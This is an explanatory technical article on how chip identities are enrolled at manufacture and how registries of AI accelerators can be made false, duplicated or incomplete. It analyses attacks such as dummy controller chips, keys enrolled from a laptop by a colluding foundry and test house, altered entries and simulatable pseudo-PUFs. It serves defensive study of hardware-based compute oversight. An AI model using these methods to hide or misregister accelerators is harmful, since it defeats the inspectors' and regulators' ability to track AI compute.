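# Enrollment of Chip Identifiers at Manufacture and the Integrity of Identity Registries

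## How enrollment works and how a bad record lets a substitute pass

Enrollment is the step in manufacturing when someone captures a chip's identifier and enters it in a registry. The identifier may be a number, a physical fingerprint or a cryptographic key, and it is meant to distinguish the chip from every other. For each enrolled chip, the registry holds a reference value, which is a copy of the identifier or data that can test it, and often the chip's owner and location. A customer or inspector later compares a chip with its reference value and takes a match to mean that it is the same chip that left the factory.

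Chipmakers use identifiers largely to improve production, because they can trace a part that fails late to the wafer it came from. The same records help catch counterfeit and stolen parts. Some researchers also want to use them to oversee AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a registry of AI chips in tamper-resistant enclosures, partly so that inspectors can pick some at random and look for signs of tampering.

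A match shows only that the chip agrees with its registry entry. If the person enrolling chips recorded the wrong data or left a chip out, the later comparison can work correctly and still mislead the inspector.

### From wafer test to the buyer

Several companies usually share the work of making one chip. OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, uses the name "Silicon Creator" for up to four of them: a designer without a factory, a foundry that makes and tests the silicon wafers, a test and assembly house (OSAT) that packages the chips and runs the final tests, and a provisioning entity that manages how the chip's first identity is loaded. AI chip companies divide the work similarly. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* lists TSMC and Samsung as foundries, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products.

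A chip begins as a die, one of many small rectangles on a wafer. Before the wafer is cut apart, a machine runs a functional test on each die and, during the test, usually writes an electronic chip identifier (ECID) into the die's write-once memory. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting chips for traceability*, the ECID holds the production lot, the wafer number, the die's x and y position on the wafer and the test program used. An industry standard, IEEE 1149.1-2013, fixes the general format (Electronic Products & Technology, 2017). Whoever runs the test, whether the foundry, a contractor or the chip company itself, is the first party able to write a false record. During the initial device test, for example, Texas Instruments programs a 64-bit number built from the lot, wafer and coordinates, according to its *Die-ID Registers*.

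The wafer then goes to the test and assembly house, which cuts it up and mounts each good die on a substrate, the small carrier inside the package. The substrate has its own dot-matrix code, which a camera reads at every stage. At the end, the house marks a barcode on the package and links it to the substrate's code in its database. The link between the barcode outside and the die inside is a database row, and an employee who can edit that row can pair the wrong die with the right barcode. Final test could catch this, because the tester powers up the chip and can read the ECID again, but the same house often runs that test. If the chip will have a key, final test is also a common time to load it or record its public half, though some makers capture an identifier as early as wafer test.

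Next, a contract manufacturer solders the package to a board, which adds a link from board to chip to the trail. *ICtoken* (2024), a proposal for tracking chips on a blockchain, describes the steps as a series of entries. The first owner enrolls the chip after fabrication and transfers it to a second owner, who reports that the board assembly is finished, links a board identifier to all the chips on it, and sells the board to a distributor. Each holder records its own step, so if the distributor sells the board without reporting the sale, the registry lists the wrong owner.

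The final buyer sees a finished board and whatever records the earlier parties passed on. Cankaya points out in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that the buyer can read the ECID through the board's test pins without opening the package. But the buyer cannot go back and watch the wafer test. Warehouse auditors deal with a similar problem by dividing the work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) advises separating physical custody of goods from the recording and approval of transactions. In chip manufacturing, the test and assembly house commonly both holds the chips and writes the record.

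### What the registry stores

For an ECID, the registry stores the number itself, which is hard to change on a finished die. Cankaya notes that fuses burn in only one direction, so an attacker can corrupt an ECID electrically but would have to open the package and rework the circuit with a focused ion beam to set it to a chosen value. Copying the number is much easier. Microchip's *Signature* describes a serial number that nobody can write or erase but that any application software can read. To pass inspection, a fake device only needs to return the same number.

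*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) suggests hiding chip IDs by storing a hash of each one, a short value that anyone can compute from the ID but nobody can reverse. The aim is that only a person holding the chip can learn its ID. This works well for a long random number but poorly for a wafer position, which has far fewer possible values. In the Texas Instruments layout, the lot, wafer and coordinates fill 46 bits, which allows about 70 trillion values. One modern graphics card could hash them all in hours and look for the match. Mixing a secret random value into each hash would prevent this search.

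A chip can be identified by a physical unclonable function, or PUF, which is a circuit whose response depends on random variation in manufacture. One example is a block of memory, which settles into a pattern of zeroes and ones at power-up. The registry stores the measured responses or a value computed from them. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes a chip that combines the responses of many PUFs and hashes the result into a 256-bit ChipID. Nobody can manufacture a second circuit with the same responses, but the ChipID is still a string of digits that can be copied. The paper's threat model includes a test facility that snoops on the ChipID during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit.

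A **key pair** is two linked numbers that a computer generates. The private key stays secret inside the chip, which uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. An inspector can therefore send a fresh random number and check the signature that comes back to confirm that the private key is at the other end of the connection. The registry needs to store only the public key. To let strangers rely on that key, the manufacturer issues an endorsement certificate, which is a statement, signed with the manufacturer's own private key, that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

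NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs work this way. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that each GPU has a Device Identity Key fused into its hardware, and an NVIDIA signing authority, the Provisioner CA, signs the matching certificate. Verification software follows the signatures through a provisioner certificate and a model certificate to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. These checks establish that NVIDIA's authority signed a certificate for the key, but not how many keys it has signed certificates for. NVIDIA serves certificates from a public web endpoint, but fetching one GPU's certificate does not give the verifier a list of all of them.

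### Correct, unique and complete

A registry can fail to be correct, unique, or complete, and these failures are easy to confuse. A registry is correct if every entry describes a real chip of the stated kind. An entry is unique if exactly one physical chip can satisfy it. The registry is complete if every chip that exists has an entry. A working chip without an entry is called unregistered.

Accountants and nuclear regulators made much the same distinctions long ago. The US rule on nuclear material inventories, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires procedures to assure "that all items are listed and no item is listed more than once". The second requirement forbids two entries for one object. The reverse problem, one entry that two objects can satisfy, hardly arises with drums of uranium, because nobody identifies a drum by a secret that can be copied and sent to someone else.

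An inspector can check a list against the world in two directions. A list-to-floor check starts with entries and looks for the objects, which tests whether listed things exist. A floor-to-list check starts with objects on site and looks for their entries, which tests whether existing things are on the list. Optro's *Inventory audit checklist and internal audit procedures* calls these "sheet to floor" and "floor to sheet". Because the two checks test different things, the US Department of Defense's *Guidance for Performing Inventory Counts* (2015) treats physical counts as evidence of both "existence and completeness". Checking only a sample may find a bad entry but can also miss it.

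### Five chips and five faults

Suppose a data centre owns five AI accelerators, A to E, and an honest registry would look like this.

| Entry | Chip | ECID (lot, wafer, x, y) | Public key | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7041, 3, 12, 5 | K1 | Hall 1 |
| 2 | B | 7041, 3, 12, 6 | K2 | Hall 1 |
| 3 | C | 7041, 3, 13, 5 | K3 | Hall 1 |
| 4 | D | 7041, 4, 2, 9 | K4 | Hall 2 |
| 5 | E | 7041, 4, 2, 10 | K5 | Hall 2 |

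Someone at the test and assembly house can create a false entry by having a cheap controller chip generate a key pair, then entering its public key as K5, the key of an accelerator. The controller goes to Hall 2 in an accelerator's housing, programmed to return the ECID in entry 5. When an inspector sends it a random number, it returns a valid signature. This dummy passes both list-to-floor and floor-to-list checks because it matches its entry. An inspector can expose the dummy by running a heavy workload that only an accelerator could finish in time, or by looking inside the package. If the slot is left empty instead, a list-to-floor check finds the gap at once.

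**Two chips with one identity.** The factory writes chip B's number and key into another accelerator, F. Entry 2 now matches both chips, and F can stand in for B whenever B is elsewhere. An inspector who examines one chip at a time will find nothing wrong, and the workload test does not help because F is a real accelerator. A full floor-to-list count exposes the duplicate if both chips are on the floor, because the second chip leads to a row that the inspector has already ticked off. If the chips are in different buildings, inspectors have to read both before anyone can carry a chip from one building to the other, and then compare the readings.

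*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* includes a rule that the registry software rejects a second enrollment under the same identity. This keeps duplicate rows out of the list, but two chips can still present the same enrolled identity. The rule also favours whoever enrolls first. If a test house enrolled a counterfeit before the genuine chip, the registry would reject the genuine chip, unless something else in the exchange tied the ChipID to the hardware.

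Even if enrollment was honest and the registry is correct, unique and complete on the day the factory closes it, a thief can later copy chip C's private key, perhaps from a factory computer that generated it. Any machine with that key can then sign as C and pass a remote check, including an ordinary server running a few lines of software. An inspector who examines the hardware on a list-to-floor visit may notice that the object in Hall 1 is not an accelerator, but will find nothing wrong if the real C is still there and the copy is in use elsewhere. Reviewing the enrollment records will not reveal the theft either, because they are accurate. Once the manufacturer learns of the theft, it can revoke C's certificate, but this also disables the genuine chip's identity.

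The theft of a manufacturer's signing key would be much worse. A thief with the Provisioner CA's private key could endorse any number of new public keys, creating false entries with valid signatures. A verifier who relied on signatures alone could not detect them, because it would have no list of enrolled keys to check them against.

**An entry altered later.** An employee with access to the database replaces the ECID and key in entry 4 with those of another accelerator, H. H then passes as chip D in both directions of checking, and D can be diverted. In discussing chip smuggling, Cankaya raises the possibility that an insider could edit production records to obscure which chips went missing, or erase the evidence that they existed. Neither kind of check finds the swap, because both rely on the current list, although an inspector who found D would see that it has no entry. The remedy is to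 compare the current list with an earlier copy, or with a published seal on one, that the insider could not alter.

**A missing entry.** The foundry makes a sixth accelerator, G, and nobody enrolls it. G does not have to survive an inspection, as the dummy behind a false entry does, because no row in the registry leads an inspector to it. The inspector can run a list-to-floor check on all five entries, with workload tests and opened packages, and find five genuine chips while G runs in another building.

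A floor-to-list check would find G immediately, but only if an inspector is at the site where G is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes random inspections of factories to check whether their production lines are making unregistered AI chips, and registration of some of the manufacturing equipment. Under *ICtoken*, a chip made without the designer's knowledge has no entry under the designer's account, so nobody can sell it under the original brand. This helps against counterfeiters, who need customers to trust the label, but does little to stop a buyer who wants unrecorded computing power and would prefer a chip with no history. *ICtoken* therefore adds a lock intended to keep such chips from working.

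G can also stand in for a missing chip. Suppose chip A has already gone to a smuggler and an inspection is due. Putting G in A's slot is enough to pass if the inspector only counts accelerators or reads a label on the board. If the inspector reads the ECID, G must have A's number. A chip that skipped enrollment may still have blank fuses, so someone could write that number into them. A signature check would stop the swap unless the cheat also had A's private key, but the workload test would not stop it because G is a real accelerator.

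## How OpenTitan security chips are enrolled on the factory floor

Chipmakers rarely publish how they enroll their products, but the OpenTitan project, coordinated by the non-profit company lowRISC, publishes both its chip's design and the procedure for giving each chip its first identity. The chip holds keys for a larger machine and checks that the machine starts with approved software. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes the enrollment procedure message by message, so a reader can see who handles the secrets at each step and who could enter a false record.

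Enrollment relies mainly on two machines on the factory floor. The tester powers up each chip and passes messages to and from it. The provisioning appliance is a local server with an attached hardware security module (HSM), a protected computer that holds signing keys and uses them without revealing them. Two cloud services support the appliance. One authenticates the appliance and sends it its secrets, and the other hosts the registry. The company that designs and sells the chip owns the signing keys, but a contractor usually owns the tester.

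### Wafer test and transport

According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, a new die can do almost nothing except accept an unlock token, a password that opens it for testing. The designers build the same token into the circuit of every OpenTitan die. The lock hinders a thief who takes untested wafers, but it does not keep out the foundry, which has the circuit layout and could in principle work out the token.

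Once the die is unlocked, the wafer tester calibrates it, tests it and burns a device identifier into it. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* specifies a 256-bit identifier, with half the bits for the hardware's origin and half for whatever the product needs. *individualize.h*, part of the factory software, describes it as a public value for identifying the chip during manufacturing. Like any readable serial number, it helps the factory track a die but does not prove a device's identity.

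To prove its identity to the appliance, the chip needs a secret that they both hold. The provisioning specification calls for an "authentication function" that both can compute but leaves its details open. OpenTitan's *test_wafer_auth_secret.h* defines a 256-bit "wafer authentication secret", stored as eight 32-bit words, for a test that writes it to the chip's flash memory. If the factory loads such a secret at wafer test, the appliance can use it to recognise the die at final test, but whoever runs the wafer test may also see the secret.

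Before the wafers travel to the test and assembly house, the tester can write further tokens into each die and lock it. Locking switches off the die's processor and debugging functions, so a thief who intercepts the shipment gets dies that do not run. The chip company can give each die its own token or use the same one for many, and this choice affects how much one leaked token exposes.

The specification also describes an optional step at this point, in which an appliance at wafer test collects all the device identifiers and tokens and sends them, encrypted, to the cloud service. The service later passes the identifiers to the appliance at the test house. This gives the chip company a list of the dies before packaging. Without this step, the company first learns of a die when the test house presents it.

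### Final test and the certificate

After packaging, the chip receives the key that will identify it for life. If the chip generates its own secrets, the steps are as follows.

1. The tester reads the device identifier through a test port and gets the matching unlock tokens from the appliance.
2. It unlocks the chip, moves it irreversibly out of the test state and loads the enrollment software. The chip checks the software's signature against public keys in its read-only memory.
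3. The chip generates its secrets from its own source of randomness and stores them in write-once memory and flash.
4. It sends out its device identifier and its new public key, with a tag computed from the shared secret.
5. The appliance checks the tag and, if it is right, signs an endorsement certificate for the public key.
6. The certificate returns to the chip with a tag of its own, which the chip checks before storing the certificate.
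7. The tester loads the factory software. The chip then compares its key with the certificate and reports the result to the tester.

The order of the first three steps matters because a chip in a test state has its debugging functions on, and anyone at the tester could inspect its internals. The hardware therefore blocks the root secrets from being loaded until the chip has left that state.

The tag is a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only someone with the shared key *k* can compute. Leaving out some formatting, the chip calculates

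tag = MAC(*k*, device identifier, public key)

and the appliance repeats the calculation with its own copy of *k*. If the tester replaced the public key with another on the way, the two results would differ and the appliance would refuse to sign. A correct tag therefore ties the new key to something that knows the secret from wafer test. It does not establish that this something is an OpenTitan chip.

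At the end of a successful run, the appliance sends the certificate to the registry, and later owners can import it from there. The factory's outside connection may fail, so the specification requires the appliance to store messages until the connection is restored. Until then, the chip has a valid certificate but no registry entry. If the stored messages never arrive, the registry will lack that entry, and a verifier who only follows signatures back to the chip company will not notice.

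OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* offers an alternative in which the chip signs its own certificate and the verifier looks it up in the registry. A chip with no entry fails the check. The right to add entries becomes as valuable as a signing key, so the specification requires the registry to accept certificates only from authenticated parties. *Device Attestation* treats trusting the registry as no different from trusting the chip company's signing authority. However, a registry can help the chip company detect fraud, because the company can compare the number of entries with the number of chips it received. Signatures alone, such as those on the NVIDIA certificates described earlier, don't provide a total to compare.

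The chip company can revoke a bad certificate only after someone discovers the problem. It does this by adding the certificate to a revocation list, which the registry passes on to owners. The certificates have an end date of 31 December 9999, the standard way to indicate that they never expire, so a false one stays valid until the chip company revokes it.

### Who could keep a copy of the secrets

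OpenTitan also lets the appliance generate the secrets and inject them into the chip. The chip first creates a temporary key pair and sends out the public half with a tag. The appliance generates the device's secrets and certificate, encrypts both so that only the temporary private key can decrypt them, and passes the package to the tester. The chip decrypts the package, checks that it came from an approved appliance and installs the contents. OpenTitan offers this method because an HSM can generate good secrets much faster than an OpenTitan chip.

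The tester sees only encrypted data, so if the foundry is honest, a test house that snoops cannot learn the chip's secrets. But the appliance has access to all of them. It writes the certificate before the chip has its secrets, so it must be able to work out the chip's key pair itself. If the chip company configured the appliance to save what it generates, or if a thief broke into the HSM, the copy would be enough to sign as the chip from any computer. No later inspection of the chip would reveal the copy, because copying the secrets changes nothing on the chip.

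With on-chip generation, the appliance receives only the public key, so it cannot save the private key. Copying the private key requires tampering with the chip or its software. A foundry could weaken the random source to make its output predictable, or someone with the chip company's software-signing key could sign enrollment software that sends out the secrets along with the public key. Both attacks are harder than saving a file on the appliance, and both leave evidence, in the silicon or in a signed program, that an investigator could in principle find.

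A buyer cannot tell from the certificate which method the factory used. The fields that OpenTitan defines cover the device identifier, whether the chip is in normal or debug mode, and hashes of its first layers of software, but not where the key came from. The buyer has to trust the factory about that, and a manufacturer of Estonian identity cards broke a rule about where keys must come from.

### If the foundry and the test house work together

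The provisioning specification does not trust either the foundry or the test house to keep the chips' secrets or the appliance's signing keys confidential, even though both can be part of the "Silicon Creator". The security model then rests on three requirements:

- Apart from the chip itself, the appliance with its HSM is the only thing on the factory floor trusted with secrets.
- Trusted components can carry out the function that authenticates a chip before it has its permanent identity.
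- The foundry "does not collude with the OSAT to attack the device authentication function".

The first case is a dishonest test house with an honest foundry. The test house controls the tester and can send the appliance whatever it likes, but it cannot compute a valid tag without the wafer authentication secret, which is 256 random bits and can't be guessed. It could try to read the secret from a chip. The test house has the tokens to put a chip in the test-unlocked state, which switches on debugging and back-door access to the chip's memory. The protection therefore holds only if the hardware prevents those functions from reaching the secret. Otherwise, the test house can cheat without the foundry's help.

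A dishonest foundry acting alone may know the secret, but the appliance is in someone else's building. The foundry can still make an altered die, load the correct secret and let an honest test house enroll it. The die will get a genuine certificate if it passes the ordinary electrical tests, because the tag shows knowledge of the secret but does not verify the circuit.

The foundry and the test house can together enroll an identity without a chip. The foundry gives the test house a device identifier and the matching secret. An employee generates a key pair on a laptop, computes the tag over the identifier and the laptop's public key, and sends all three to the appliance through the tester. Because the tag is correct, the HSM signs a certificate, which the appliance sends to the registry. The private key stays on the laptop, and the employee can copy it to any number of machines. In injection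 mode, the laptop instead sends a temporary public key and receives a full set of device secrets.

The other safeguards do not stop this. The signature on the enrollment software prevents a genuine chip from running a rogue program, but the laptop does not run the enrollment software. The result of the final comparison between key and certificate goes to the tester, which the test house controls. The HSM keeps its signing key safe but uses it to sign a false statement. This creates a false entry like the dummy's in the example of the five accelerators, but with a genuine signature.

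The specification adds "although some mitigations are considered" to its non-collusion requirement, but does not name the mitigations there. Some parts of the procedure would at least limit the damage from collusion. If the appliance accepts only identifiers collected at wafer test, the test house cannot invent its own. If the appliance also rejects reused identifiers, each false certificate uses up an entry on the list. But both checks depend on the list from wafer test, which the foundry itself may report.

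Suppose a wafer yields 500 good dies and the foundry reports 520 identifiers. The test house enrolls 500 chips and 20 laptop keys, ships the 500 chips and reports that 20 parts failed. Some parts always fail, so the chip company may notice nothing odd. It could ask for the failed parts back. It could also revoke every certificate whose chip it did not receive. This would remove all 20 false certificates and few others, because chips get certificates only after passing the electrical tests and few should fail later. In injection mode, the specification also requires a counter that rises with each package of secrets, and the chip company could compare its total with the number of chips delivered.

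Counting does not detect a swap, because the totals still match if the test house enrolls a laptop key under a real chip's identifier and ships the chip. The chip's own key would then have no certificate. An honest buyer would discover this the first time the chip had to identify itself, but a buyer who had paid for the laptop key would not complain. These checks also miss a good die that the foundry never reports, since the die never reaches the appliance or appears on the list.

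The likelihood of such collusion depends on who the buyer's enemies are. The two companies may be in different countries and have little to gain from counterfeiting a cheap security chip together. But a government that wanted false identities for AI accelerators could pressure both companies if they were in its territory. Some manufacturers also run wafer test and final test themselves, in which case the assumption is that two departments of the same company won't collude.

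### Caliptra's three arrangements

Caliptra applies a similar procedure to larger chips. It is a root of trust, a block inside a data-centre processor or accelerator that holds the chip's identity and checks its software. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes the design, says Caliptra can also derive identities and sign for other parts of the same chip. A false Caliptra identity could therefore make an entire accelerator appear genuine.

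CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a sequence in which the tester first has a secret seed written into the chip's fuses. The Caliptra block derives a key pair from the seed and produces a certificate request containing the public key, along with a MAC. The tester forwards both to an HSM, which checks the MAC and endorses the key. The HSM can check the MAC only if it shares a secret with the chip, so Caliptra has the same weakness as OpenTitan. Anyone else who learns that secret and can reach the HSM can get a made-up request endorsed. CHIPS Alliance does not require vendors to follow the guide to use the Caliptra trademark, so a buyer cannot infer from the name how a vendor enrolled its chips.

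The party that runs these steps varies. In *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, Trippel, Munjal and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by who builds the chip and for whom.

| Arrangement | Who collects the public key | Who endorses it | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner builds chips for itself | Owner | Owner, at once or later from a secure database | Chips from its own provisioning equipment |
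| A vendor builds for one owner | Vendor, which sends it securely to the owner | Owner, when it takes in the chips | Chips with a secret but no endorsed certificate |
| A vendor builds for the open market | Vendor | Vendor | Chips with a certificate |

A buyer on the open market relies entirely on the vendor. If the vendor endorsed a thousand keys that belong to no chip, the chips the buyer purchased would still work and would not reveal the extra keys.

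When a vendor builds for one owner, the owner can withhold its endorsement until a chip is on the owner's bench and has signed a fresh random number. A request made on a laptop then gets no endorsement, because no matching chip arrives. Of the three arrangements, this is the safest against this fault for an owner who buys from an outside vendor. It does not protect against a vendor that kept a copy of a real chip's seed, and the owner will not learn of extra chips that the vendor made and sold elsewhere.

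An owner that builds for itself doesn't rely on a vendor's records, although it may still use an outside foundry. This is the worst arrangement for an arms inspector or export-control officer, because the company under inspection collects the keys, endorses them and keeps the database. It could add a dummy or leave out a thousand accelerators without anyone else's cooperation. The same problem exists to a lesser degree when a vendor collects the keys and the owner endorses them. An inspector would want to receive the list directly from the vendor.

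### Enrolling a chip again after delivery

An owner who distrusts the factory can give the chip a new identity. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the current owner releases the chip with a signed command and endorses the next owner's public keys. The chip checks the endorsement, erases the old owner's data and generates a new random root secret, from which it derives a key called the Owner Identity. The chip's factory key, the Creator Identity, signs a certificate for the Owner Identity. The new owner can then endorse the Owner Identity with its own signing authority and add it to its own registry.

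This repairs the damage from a copied factory secret only for verifiers who insist on the new owner's endorsement or look the key up in the owner's registry. A thief who saved the secrets at the factory does not know the new random value, so he cannot compute the Owner Identity. But he can still use the copied Creator Identity to sign a certificate for a key of his own and present that key as the chip's new identity. A verifier who accepts any chain of signatures leading back to the factory will accept the thief's key.

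The owner must also be sure it is enrolling the right device. OpenTitan lets an owner's provisioning service enroll chips remotely, after checking the request against the chip's factory certificates and the owner's internal registry. A thief with a copy of the factory key would pass both checks and could enroll another machine before the real chip came online. Enrolling each chip by cable, in a room the owner controls, prevents this. OpenTitan also allows owner enrollment in the factory, with the same tester and appliance, but an owner worried about the factory gains much less from enrolling there.

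A second enrollment by the owner does not reveal whether a chip registered as an accelerator is a dummy, which still takes a check of the hardware. If the foundry and the test house obtained an accelerator's certificate for a cheap controller chip, the controller can generate a new random secret, and the owner's service will endorse it. The owner's registry then contains a false entry signed by the owner. Re-enrollment also does not find missing chips, since an owner can only enroll the ones it has.

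Each transfer also makes the chip's history harder to follow, because the Owner Identity changes with the owner. OpenTitan expects an owner that uses its own signing authority to keep a table linking each Owner Identity to the factory identity, so that a factory revocation still applies to the right chip. Some updates to the chip's early software can invalidate the factory certificate. The buyer of a used chip then has to trust a certificate supplied by the seller, unless owners share a registry.

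Caliptra's counterpart is field entropy, random bits written to the chip after manufacturing. CHIPS Alliance's fuse map reserves four 8-byte fields for it, or 256 bits, and each bit can be burned only once. On the open market, a chip arrives with its certificate signed and its field entropy blank. The key in that certificate therefore cannot depend on the new bits, or the certificate would stop matching once the owner wrote them. The bits can only protect a separate key, which someone must endorse and verifiers must ask for, as with OpenTitan's Owner Identity. A vendor that kept the factory seed could not compute that key without also learning the new bits.

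It matters to an inspector whether the chip or its owner chooses the secret bits. OpenTitan's chip generates its new owner secret internally. If a Caliptra owner instead chooses the field entropy on its own computer, it can keep a copy. If the vendor also gave it the factory seed, the owner could calculate the chip's new private key and load it into a dummy, even if it had re-enrolled the chip exactly as the procedure required.

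## Silicon fingerprints when the manufacturer may be dishonest

A PUF does not remove the need to trust the manufacturer, although it seems to avoid the problem of keys copied at the factory because nobody chooses its responses and the chip does not need to store them. A dishonest manufacturer can cheat when building the circuit or during the first measurement, against which everyone later compares the chip.

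### Measuring the fingerprint

A PUF takes an input, called a challenge, and returns a string of bits, called a response. To enroll a chip, an operator applies challenges and stores each one with its response. A verifier later sends the chip one of these challenges and compares the new response with the stored one.

The number of possible challenges depends on the design. An SRAM PUF uses ordinary memory. The challenge is a memory address, and a slight mismatch between the two halves of each cell determines its response. *DUFT* (Imam, Zafar and Munir, 2026) puts the number of addresses between 2^10 and 2^30, few enough for an attacker to read them all. An arbiter PUF races two signals through a chain of switches, and the response records which one arrives first. Each challenge bit sets one switch, so a chain of 64 switches accepts 2^64 challenges, far more than anyone could try. Engineers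 therefore call SRAM PUFs weak and arbiter PUFs strong.

Two readings of the same chip rarely agree in every bit, because temperature and electrical noise tip the most evenly balanced cells one way or the other. The verifier therefore counts the bits that differ, *d*, and allows for some errors:

accept if *d*(stored response, new response) ≤ *t*

A higher threshold *t* rejects fewer genuine chips but accepts more wrong ones. Suppose the chip on the bench is a different one of the same design, and each of its *n* bits agrees with the stored bit half the time, independently of the others. The chance of accepting it is then

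P(false accept) = [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *t*)] / 2^*n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* bits differ. For a 128-bit response and a threshold of 32, this comes to 6.4 × 10⁻⁹, or about 1 in 156 million. If noise flips each bit of a genuine chip with a probability of 10%, the verifier expects about 13 differences and wrongly rejects about 1 reading in 3.6 million. An inspector who finds an unlabelled chip and compares it with a million registry entries has a much higher chance of some false match, about 0.6%.

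The formula depends heavily on the bits being independent. Imam and colleagues mention correlation between neighbouring memory cells among the imperfections designers have to correct. In an extreme case, where the 128 bits are 64 identical pairs, the chance of a false accept rises to about 1 in 26,000. Measuring many chips is therefore a better guide to the false-accept rate than the length of the response. The formula also covers only accidental matches, and a cheat who knows the stored response can return it without error.

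### The trusted party in the secure room

Researchers who design PUF protocols commonly assume that the stored response is genuine and that nobody else has it. Imam and colleagues describe the standard procedure as collecting the challenges and responses "in a completely secure environment". *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (Yadav, Dixit and Kasbekar, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a ground station enrolls each drone and keeps the registry. It assumes that the station is trustworthy and has a secure channel to the drone during enrollment, and that an attacker cannot clone the PUF.

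These assumptions are reasonable for an operator that enrolls its own drones, but not when the party holding the reader is under suspicion. DUFT chains many memory readings together so that three small memories accept a very large number of inputs, but every output still depends only on the input, the contents of the memories and a map of which cells are stable. With 13-bit addresses and 32 bits at each address, the three memories hold 96 kilobytes in total. A dishonest operator who saved their contents and the map during enrollment could compute every later response on a laptop.

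A strong PUF has too many responses to copy, but Yadav and colleagues point out that an attacker who collects enough of them can train a model to predict the rest. A test house has the chip on its tester and can collect as many responses as it has time for.

Some designers keep the responses out of the registry altogether, so that a thief who steals the registry cannot impersonate the devices. A plain hash of the response would not work, because a single flipped bit changes the hash completely. The drone in Yadav and colleagues' scheme first runs a fuzzy extractor, an error-correcting procedure that recovers the same secret *s* from slightly different readings with the help of extra data saved at enrollment. It then computes

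commitment = H(drone identity, public key, *s*)

where H is a hash function. The ground station stores the identity, the public key and this commitment, but neither *s* nor any response.

In the published steps, the ground station checks a drone by recomputing the commitment from *s* and reproducing the PUF's response, but it has kept neither *s* nor the response. The station could instead ask the drone for a signature, since each drone also encrypts a private key under *s* and the registry holds the matching public key. But the commitment only fixes the value that the drone reported at enrollment. If the manufacturer could work out *s* because of how it built the PUF, the registry would hold a valid commitment to a secret that the manufacturer also knows.

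### A foundry that reads the key first

In *COMA*, Azar, Farahmand and colleagues (2019) assume instead that the foundry is hostile. Their design is for companies that need an advanced foundry but fear that it will copy the circuit or make extra chips. The company disguises the circuit so that it works only after receiving an unlock key, which is kept off the chip. The key comes from either a companion chip in the same package, made by a trusted foundry, or a remote server. The PUF on the untrusted chip supplies a second key, which encrypts the traffic between that chip and the companion chip or server. Anyone who learns this second key can recover the unlock key, so the first reading of the PUF has to be confidential.

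The simplest way to protect that reading uses two sets of fuses. The chip's designer, acting as the enrollment authority, would burn the first set to open a path from the PUF to the outside, record the key, and then burn the second set to close the path permanently. Azar and colleagues object that the foundry, which has the chip before the designer does, could burn the first set itself, read the key and repair the fuses. The designer would then receive a chip that looked as if nobody had read it.

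In COMA, a small circuit on the chip encrypts each response with the enrollment authority's public key, and the chip has no path for reading a response unencrypted. The designer places the key in the chip's layout or in write-once memory.

1. The authority, in its own secure facility, sends the PUF several challenges of its choice.
2. The chip encrypts the responses and sends them out.
3. The authority decrypts them with its private key, which the foundry does not have.
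4. The authority picks one of the challenges at random and fixes it permanently in the chip.
5. It stores the matching response in the trusted companion chip or on the server.

Azar and colleagues allow only strong PUFs, so that the foundry cannot measure every response in advance. A foundry that ran the encryption circuit would get only ciphertext.

The encryption hides the response but does not prove that it came from a chip, because anyone can encrypt a made-up number with a public key. The authority therefore has to have the actual chip in hand when it measures the response, as COMA requires. If a test house measured the chips and passed on the results, it could send made-up responses encrypted on a laptop, much as the colluding companies in the OpenTitan example could enroll a laptop's key. COMA's protection also depends on the foundry building the circuit as drawn. If the foundry added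 a wire from the PUF to a test pin, it could read the responses before they were encrypted.

A foundry can also leave out the PUF. Azar and colleagues describe a "pseudo-PUF", a small cipher with a fixed key that the foundry knows. The chip encrypts each challenge under this key and returns the result as its response:

response = E(*k*, challenge)

The responses look random, and the authority can enroll them without noticing anything wrong. Once the foundry learns the challenge, it can compute any response, including the one the authority picks at random. If every chip had the same *k*, two chips would give identical responses, and the authority could catch the fraud by comparing them. A careful foundry would derive a different *k* for each chip from its serial number and flip a few response bits at random to imitate a real PUF, which is never perfectly stable.

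Azar and colleagues criticise an earlier design, FORTIS, for putting the same key pair in every chip. An attacker could then imitate a chip in software and ask the designer for the unlock key. The pseudo-PUF makes this attack possible again, but only for the foundry.

Azar and colleagues propose detecting a cipher by its side effects. A cipher would probably take up a different area and draw different power from a real PUF, so the authority could measure power consumption while the chip works. The responses may also reveal a cipher. When two challenges differ in a single bit, an arbiter PUF tends to give related responses, because the signals take almost the same route, while a cipher gives unrelated ones. They leave these tests to future work, and a foundry could prepare for the second by building a circuit that simulates the race between signals, with delays derived from a secret seed.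 Its responses would then be related in the expected way. Such a circuit would be larger than a simple cipher, which might make it easier to detect by its power consumption.

### Malicious PUFs

*PUFs in Security Protocols* (Rührmair and van Dijk, 2013) defines a "bad PUF" as hardware that nobody can tell from a proper PUF by sending challenges and reading responses, but which has hidden properties that allow cheating. The simplest kind is a simulatable PUF. In one example, the pseudo-PUF, the manufacturer builds in a pseudorandom function and keeps the seed. If the function is cryptographically strong, testing through the chip's interface can't distinguish its outputs from random ones.

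Another kind, the challenge-logging PUF, contains a genuine PUF and a hidden memory that records every challenge it receives. When someone enters a secret access challenge, the PUF returns the whole log and erases it. If the set of possible challenges is large enough, an honest user would almost never enter the secret one by accident.

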